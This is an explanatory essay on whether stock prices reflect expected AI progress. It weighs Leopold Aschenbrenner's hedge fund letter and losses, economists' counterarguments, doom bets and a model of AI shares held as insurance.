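Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a June 2024 essay that governments, businesses and investors underestimated how quickly AI would transform the economy (Buchwald 2026, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). He then founded Situational Awareness, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund that can borrow money and bet against shares). In a letter to its investors on 24 November 2026, he called the gap between the AI labs and the markets "the widest since ChatGPT" and forecast superintelligence in 2028.

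Aschenbrenner estimates that American share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). Other figures in the letter nearly reproduce that range. He expects leading developers' revenue to grow about fourfold in a normal year, as 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026) reports. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October, and professional investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027. Measured in normal years of growth, those forecasts are

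log(120 ÷ 81) ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.28 and log(200 ÷ 81) ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.65.

If this is how he reached his estimate, it measures expected revenue and is weak evidence of what investors think models will be able to do. Competition could force prices down so far that revenue advances by half a year while capability advances by a full year, and investors who expected that would not be underestimating AI.

His own forecast for Anthropic is $1.2 trillion, which would require nearly two years of normal growth in 14 months. He expects Claude to do half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, which would speed up later progress. He admits that he assumed the curve behind those dates and did not fit it to data.

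Professional investors might miss AI progress because they work far from the labs. A column from The Economist, carried by the Hindustan Times as *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*, describes Silicon Valley and Wall Street as two cultures that no longer understand each other. Aschenbrenner's fund, by contrast, has shared an office with Dwarkesh Patel and arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. His wife is Dario Amodei's chief of staff. People this close to the labs hear about progress early, but they are surrounded by people whose wealth depends on optimism about it.

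### How the Situational Awareness fund has done

Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, leaving it up 88.5% for the year to September, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). The figures are consistent with each other (5.39 × 0.35 ≈ 1.89) and come from Aschenbrenner's letter, which The Wall Street Journal reviewed. They exclude the sell-off that began in October, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*.

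Nearly all the damage came in July. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming* reports that at the start of the month the fund held $1.60 of shares for each dollar of its own money. It had also sold $1 of shares short, meaning that it had borrowed them and sold them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. If the shares it owned fell 30% and the ones it had sold short rose 19%, each dollar would lose

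1.6 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.19 = 67 cents,

which was the fund's loss that month. It would then have 33 cents of its own money behind $2.31 of positions, or seven times its capital, compared with 2.6 times at the start. To get back to 2.6 times, it would have to close more than 60% of them.

The real shares moved by different amounts, but the fund was forced to sell in the same way. As prices fell, banks demanded more collateral and Aschenbrenner sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, adds that rival traders worked out what he owned and bet against it. Citadel bought most of his public portfolio for over 10% less than market value, and the fund shrank from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion.

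The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the data-centre boom he predicted is happening, and that some of the shares recovered soon after he sold. But borrowing does not account for the whole loss. He had bet that AI would ruin software companies, and shares in several of them rose by as much as 50% in July. The fund's record shows that a believer in fast progress could make a fortune from chip shares before mid-2026, but not that those shares were too cheap, since they would also have risen if investors had become too enthusiastic.

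### The case that prices are about right

Capability can advance quickly while the economy changes slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. They argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress will. For example, AI may find a drug in days, but clinical trials still take years.

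They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and his colleagues do not discuss share prices, but their argument is a reason for investors to stay calm about record benchmark scores. Competition between developers is another, because it passes much of the benefit of AI progress to customers. The Economist thinks Google or OpenAI might compete away Anthropic's profits, and that a single company powerful enough to dominate the economy would probably end up under government control. Investors could therefore expect superintelligence without placing a high value on the company that builds it.

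Anthropic's sales are the best evidence against slow AI adoption. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, far faster than organisations usually change. Much of that growth came from coding, where customers can check the results, so it doesn't settle how fast adoption will be outside coding.

Basil Halperin, one of the three economists who used interest rates to test whether investors expected transformative AI, thinks markets are good at predicting the future. He told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that AI companies could keep growing very fast, as internet companies did in the late 1990s, without the economy growing by 30% a year in the next five years, or perhaps the next 20. He added that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. So prices could be about right even if a large boom is coming.

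### The case that prices are too high

The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing in Mint, describes two ways that data centres could earn less than their investors expect. AI may improve companies' productivity less than promised. Or companies may use open-weight models to build small ones that run on their own computers.

He argues that a fall in share prices would hurt shareholders without necessarily causing a crisis, and he worries more about debt. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders, finance much of the construction. They get most of their money from institutions such as pension funds and insurers, and they also borrow from banks. Some package their loans into bonds and sell them, and the public can't find out who holds the riskier parts. His argument shows who would suffer if AI revenue disappointed, but it isn't evidence that it will.

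AI companies also finance one another. 虎嗅网 reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has drawn attention to this circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. At a profit margin of 56%, like Nvidia's, the chip maker reports an extra $5.6 billion in profit. If investors assume that the sale will recur every year and pay 14 times annual profit, they add $78 billion to the chip maker's value, although no outside customer has paid anything.

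The chip maker gets shares in the developer for its money, so the danger depends on how much of the developer's spending comes from suppliers. Suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at its listing. That would cover more than six months of Anthropic's spending on computing, but only about 3% of what it has promised to spend. Customers, lenders and other investors have to provide the rest.

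### Why believers in short timelines don't correct prices

Investors who know that shares are too cheap may not buy enough to correct the price, because they might have to wait a long time for others to agree. Someone who buys shares worth twice their price earns 100% if other investors come round within a year, 15% a year if it takes five years, and 7% a year if it takes ten. An investor who had borrowed at 7% would gain almost nothing after ten years, and lenders might demand their money back during a bad month long before then. Elon Musk, commenting on Aschenbrenner's letter, agreed about what AI would be able to do but warned that the timing of investments "matters immensely".

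Investors who believe in rapid AI progress must also work out which companies will profit. Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic to win and Nvidia to lose value, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). Suppose an investor knows that one of five equally valued developers will be worth eight times as much in five years and the others nothing, but not which one will succeed. Buying one at random would lose everything four times out of five. Buying all five would earn 60%, or just under 10% a year, which is no more than shareholders usually want from a risky company. Even that gain would disappear if the winner were a company that hasn't been founded yet.

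Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to trade on. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who expect an AI disaster to buy put options, which give their owners the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date and so gain value in a crash. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he dismisses the reply that these people already own AI shares, which he calls an easy bet because shares bring a normal return even if the buyer's theory is wrong. He also thinks that if markets are bad at pricing distant risks, there is even more reason to buy puts. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk*, the challenge assumes that prices would fall before a disaster if the people who expect it could convince others it was coming. On that assumption, those who refuse to bet must think they can't convince anyone.

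*You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 Economist column carried by Hindustan Times, argues that investors can trade on milder AI dangers but not on extinction, because nobody would be left to pay out on the bet. Fear of AI-assisted hacking, for example, has helped to double the share price of the security company CrowdStrike in six months, to nearly 200 times its expected earnings. But insurers have little evidence from which to price new AI risks, and several have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks from their policies.

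The strength of Cowen's challenge depends on how soon someone expects the disaster. Suppose a two-year put costs 2% of the value of a share index and pays 40% if the index collapses. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster, spread evenly over ten years, sees a 2% chance in any two-year period, so the put is worth 0.02 × 40% = 0.8% to them, less than it costs. Someone who sees a 50% chance in the next two years should value it at 20% and buy as many as possible, but only if other investors will panic early enough for the money to be useful. Slow Boring gives another reason not to buy, which is that most people who worry about AI safety expect a boom first, and their investment advice has been along the lines of "buy Nvidia".

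The economist Bryan Caplan has found people willing to bet with him on the end of the world. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Bet On It, 2026), he says he paid Greg Colburn $250, which Colburn will repay as $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. This is a loan at an interest rate of at least 19% a year above inflation. At 10%, Colburn would owe about $366 in 2030, and he would owe nothing at either rate if the world ended. Even someone certain of doom should therefore prefer a cheaper loan, so turning down Caplan's terms is weak evidence about a person's beliefs.

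How people save reveals more about their beliefs. *You can't really bet on doom* relays an anecdote about someone who predicted catastrophe but avoided saying whether he still saved for retirement. Borrowing at low interest rates, as Chow and colleagues advised, would also show belief in short timelines.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

High prices for AI shares might reflect fear of AI as well as hope. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest of the paper.

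In the model, there is a small chance each year of a singularity, a sudden jump in what AI can produce. When one happens, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving the household 25% poorer. The dividends of AI companies grow to 3.2 times their previous size, and those of other companies to 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay most when households most need money, so households will pay extra for them in advance. The table gives share prices as a multiple of yearly dividends.

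| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk makes AI shares less valuable, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance the shares provide. If the model is right, someone who compares AI share prices only with expected profits will think the prices are too high, even when investors are behaving sensibly.

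The extra price exists because households can't buy the assets that would protect them fully, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that don't exist yet. Public listings should therefore reduce it, although Anthropic has sold only about 8% of its shares to the public. Chen's evidence is thin. It is mostly that the Nasdaq has risen faster than the S&P 500 since 2015, which faster profit growth at technology companies could also explain. The model assumes that AI makes most people poorer, which employment figures do not yet show.

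### How investors' doubts can slow AI down

Prices also affect how quickly AI advances. Developers must pay for computing long before it earns them anything, so they rely on outside money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at its listing, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). If it had sold the same shares at their low a week later, it would have raised about $9 billion less, a difference nearly as large as its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

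On 21 November a user of the forum LessWrong, Pretentious Penguin (2026), in *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*, asked whether superintelligence might be one to five years away if investment continued, but held up because investors wouldn't pay for the computing. Aschenbrenner's figures give a rough idea of the delay. He estimates that effective computing grows about tenfold a year, with hardware and better algorithms each contributing a factor of roughly three. If a shortage of money halved the growth from hardware, effective computing would grow fivefold. Progress would then run at

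log 5 ÷ log 10 ≈ 70%

of its usual speed, and a year's progress would take about 17 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need computing to test new algorithms.

The slowdown would take time to appear, since developers and cloud companies have already contracted for much of the computing they will use in the next year or two. It would also affect some developers more than others. Google can pay for much of its computing from its other businesses, while OpenAI had found only $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted by early November. Investors' doubts could therefore shift the lead to richer companies without slowing frontier progress much.

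Fear of AI can also slow its development through politics. In an example from Chen's model, a very cautious household would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to stop AI development, even though 70% of singularities would make it richer. It would let development continue if it could buy stakes in the AI companies it currently cannot invest in. Chen warns in the preface that the general result holds only without extinction risk. Still, the votes against data centres in November show that opposition can affect construction as well as share prices.

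### What would separate the three views

Another record benchmark score would be little help in judging whether prices are right, because people who think they are too low and people who think they are about right both expect models to keep improving quickly. Revenue would be more informative. Aschenbrenner forecasts that Anthropic's revenue will reach a rate of $420 billion a year by the end of 2027, even under heavy restrictions, while analysts expect a total of $130 billion for 2027.

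| What to watch | Prices are too low | Prices are about right | Prices are too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | $420 billion or more | $120–200 billion | Well below $120 billion |
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Expert reviewers start accepting the papers | Reviewers keep rejecting most of them | Either |
| Customers' profits from AI | Rise quickly | Rise slowly as companies reorganise | Stay flat while developers cut prices |
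| Loans for data centres | Borrowers repay easily | A few weak borrowers fail | Defaults reach insurers and pension funds |

These signs could still be misleading. Anthropic might fall short of $120 billion because customers didn't want more AI, or because investors' doubts had left it without enough computing to serve them. The rental price of spare computing, which Aschenbrenner expects to rise steeply, would help distinguish these causes. If revenue disappointed while rents rose, a computing shortage would be the likelier cause. If rents fell too, customers probably wanted less AI than investors had paid for.
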